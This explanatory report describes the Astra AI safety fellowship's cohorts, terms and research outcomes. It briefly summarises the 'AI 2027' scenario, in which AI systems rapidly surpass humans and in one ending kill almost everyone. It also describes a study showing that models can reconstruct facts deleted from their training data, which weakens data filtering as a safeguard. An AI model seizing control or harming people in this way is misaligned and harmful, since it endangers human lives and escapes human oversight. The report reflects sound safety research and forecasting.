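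Some fellows also had prior experience. Eli Lifland, a forecaster in the first cohort, had worked on Elicit, an AI research assistant, according to AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, a May 2023 survey of experts, thanks an Aryan Bhatt for suggestions. If he is the Aryan Bhatt who became an Astra fellow, he already knew people in the field before Astra began.

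The same doubt applies to the almost identical share that MATS reports for its alumni. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help show how much Astra added. Constellation should know who those applicants were, but it offers no such comparison. It has also disclosed less than MATS did about the same winter. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports a cohort of 63 and average ratings from both scholars and mentors.

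### Five fellows

Constellation quotes five members of the first cohort on its program page. It presumably picked people with good things to say, but the five differ in how much they credit to Astra.

Michael Chen gives the fellowship the most credit for his job. He worked with METR during the fellowship, joined its policy team immediately afterward, and says that taking part "directly led to my current role". Bhatt says that his mentor, Buck Shlegeris, taught him a lot about doing good research, which eventually led to his job at Redwood, where he now runs a team. Martín Soto, now at the UK AI Security Institute, is grateful for his many conversations with his mentor and others in the office, which he calls a source of knowledge and opportunities, but he doesn't say that they got him the job.

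Lifland and Romeo Dean began working with Daniel Kokotajlo through Astra, and say the scenario they started there became *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the next few years of AI published in spring 2025. In the story, AI systems nearly automate coding by early 2027, speed up their own development, and within about a year far surpass the best humans at every cognitive task. In one ending, they kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the leading company slows down for a few months and ends up with AI that does what people want, partly by luck.

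The dates support Lifland and Dean's account. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland says he wrote the first version in early 2024, while Astra was running, with Kokotajlo "helping a bit". The project went on for about a year afterward. Thomas Larsen joined in mid-2024, Dean worked part-time on the computing and security forecasts, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. Lifland thinks Alexander probably contributed a great deal to the scenario's success. Astra can reasonably be credited with bringing the first collaborators together and giving them time to write a draft, but with much less of the finished scenario.

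Kokotajlo might well have written something similar without the program. In 2021 he had published a forecast of the years to 2026 and promised a sequel. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, his job at OpenAI limited what he could speculate about in public, and after leaving in mid-2024 he founded the AI Futures Project to produce the sequel. Lifland and Dean say they cofounded the organization. Both accounts could be true if Kokotajlo started it and they were part of the founding team. The organization now lists Kokotajlo as executive director, Lifland as a research lead and Dean as a researcher.

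All of these five people except Soto ended up working with their advisor or the advisor's organization. This suggests that Astra worked partly as a three-month job trial. An employer who has watched someone do research for twelve weeks can hire with much less risk than one who has only read an application. A program could place many fellows this way even if it taught them little, though Bhatt, at least, says he learned a lot.

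Four of the roughly 20 first fellows are on Constellation's current list of mentors: Bhatt, Lifland, Dean and Jan Betley of Owain Evans's research group, Truthful AI. That is a good result within two years if the field was short of people who could supervise, though Lifland might have become a mentor without the fellowship.

### Research from the first cohort

Betley coauthored *Connecting the Dots* (2024) with two other Astra fellows, Johannes Treutlein and Dami Choi. Evans, an Astra advisor, was also a coauthor. The paper examines whether a language model could still piece together a dangerous fact from hints in other documents if developers deleted every statement of it from the training data.

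To test this, the researchers gave five cities meaningless names such as "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 to predict how far each was from known cities. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometers away, so no single distance revealed much about the hidden city's location. The training data never named the hidden city, but the model could afterward identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its food. In other tests, models trained only on the results of coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased. GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples into the prompt instead of training on them. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and on complicated patterns, but it shows that a model can still learn a fact that has been deleted from its training data.

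Another project was more mathematical. People who worry about AI takeover often imagine a system that coherently pursues a goal, but "coherently" is hard to define. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, a post from March 2024, proposes a preliminary definition. Roughly, a system's behavior is coherent to the extent that it looks more like the result of picking a goal at random and pursuing it as well as possible than like behavior picked at random.

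Richard Ngo mentored this project. Ryan Kidd of MATS had listed him as an advisor on governance, so Astra's research was somewhat broader than the list suggested. The definition resembles work in agent foundations, which two LessWrong readers had complained was missing. Soto, another fellow, and Kokotajlo, another fellow's advisor, also gave feedback, as Constellation had hoped people in its office would.

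Astra's contribution to other work is harder to separate out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) mentions Astra in its acknowledgments, alongside Constellation's visiting program and a second shared office. The Alignment Research Center funded the work, and a program in Cambridge brought some of its authors together.

### A second cohort, two years later

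Constellation opened applications for another round on 28 August 2025. A few days later, the computer science department at the University of Southern California forwarded the announcement to its doctoral students in *Berkeley Constellation Astra Fellowship Opportunity* (2025), which calls the round "the second Astra Fellowship". Fellows started on 5 January 2026, almost exactly two years after the first cohort.

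Constellation didn't explain the gap in its notices. A lack of money alone seems an unlikely reason, because Open Philanthropy had made large grants in 2024 that covered fellowships. Constellation was expanding its visiting program at the time and may not have had the staff to run both, but this is a guess. Whatever the reason, Astra took about 20 fellows in two years, while MATS took three times as many in a single winter. A program that small could not have made much difference to a shortage of researchers.

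The second timetable gave people with jobs more notice. Constellation sent acceptances on 6 November, 60 days before the start, compared with 38 days in 2023. The program ran for twelve weeks, like the first, followed by an extension to the end of June.

Three members of this cohort, Harry Mayne, Yong Zheng-Xin and Andy Wang, praise their mentors and peers on the program page, but it is too early to judge their careers. Constellation also says that Astra fellows independently evaluated Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model. These fellows were presumably from the second cohort, since the model is much newer than the first cohort.

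### The terms in 2024 and 2026

A third cohort was due to run from September 2026 to February 2027. Constellation had replaced the separate research fields in its 2025 posting with two streams. The *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* covers machine learning experiments on subjects such as alignment and model evaluation, while the *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* covers subjects such as how to prevent a small group from using AI to concentrate power.

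| | First cohort, 2024 | Third cohort, 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks | About 5 months |
| Stipend | $15,000 for ten weeks | $8,400 a month |
| Housing | Paid | Not listed |
| Computing budget | None announced | Up to $15,000 a month, empirical stream |
| Meetings with advisor | Up to the advisor | Weekly |
| Research manager | None announced | Weekly meetings |
| Help finding a job or founding an organization | None announced | Yes |

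The first fellows received about $6,500 a month and free housing. The new stipend is $1,900 a month higher, but if the new fellows pay their own rent, most of the increase could go to rent in Berkeley.

The computing budget is a bigger change. An empirical fellow could spend $75,000 on computing over five months, nearly twice the $42,000 stipend. Without a budget, a fellow studying current models may be unable to test a good idea. MATS offers less of both, $1,250 a week in stipend and $2,000 in computing, though cleverhack notes that it provides housing in Berkeley.

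Each fellow now also meets weekly with two people, one who knows the subject and one whose job is to keep the project moving. MATS had introduced research managers in the winter of Astra's first cohort.

Some AI companies also run fellowships with Constellation. OpenAI (2026) announced one that runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, with desks alongside the other fellows in Berkeley. OpenAI gives its fellows a stipend, computing resources and mentors, but no access to its internal systems. The three OpenAI and Anthropic mentors on Astra's list take part through their employers' programs.

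### The shortage of strategists

While recruiting for the strategy stream in April 2026, Constellation described what the field lacked much more explicitly than it had in 2023. It wanted more people who understood AI safety well enough to spot a neglected problem and take responsibility for solving it, if necessary by founding an organization. Employers in its building had said they looked for strong strategic thinking and high agency, meaning the drive to act without instructions. They often found too little of either, even in candidates from established safety programs.

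Constellation did not name these employers or say how many there were, and it had a motive to report the complaint because it was advertising a remedy. Still, the complaint is credible, partly because it implies a criticism of programs like Astra. It is also consistent with the hiring trouble that Redwood's staff predicted in 2021.

Finding supervisors seems to have become easier, at least for Constellation, which lists 34 mentors for strategy and governance and 11 for empirical research, although some may take only one fellow or none. Thirteen of the 34 work for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. These mentors should be good at judging which projects are worth starting, but a fellow who hopes to found an organization may later have to ask a mentor's employer for funding.

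The new stream is also aimed less at newcomers. Constellation sought people with several years in AI safety, junior researchers who might already have completed MATS, and professionals from fields such as law or national security who had some exposure to the subject. It was willing to support independent research without a mentor for a few of the most experienced. The empirical stream remains more open to newcomers. Constellation asks its applicants for strong programming skills but only basic knowledge of machine learning and AI safety.

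If Astra admits people who already work in AI safety, future job figures will be harder to interpret, because many of those fellows will be working in the field afterward whether or not the program helped.

### The current cohort

If the third cohort kept to its schedule, it was a little over halfway through by early December 2026. Little about it is public so far, and results would be surprising this early. On 16 September, Isaac O (2026) advertised the fellowship on a scholarship site as *Astra Fellowship 2027*, which could mean a fourth round or just the third, due to end in 2027. cleverhack's directory, updated on 4 November, listed only a form for people interested in future cohorts.
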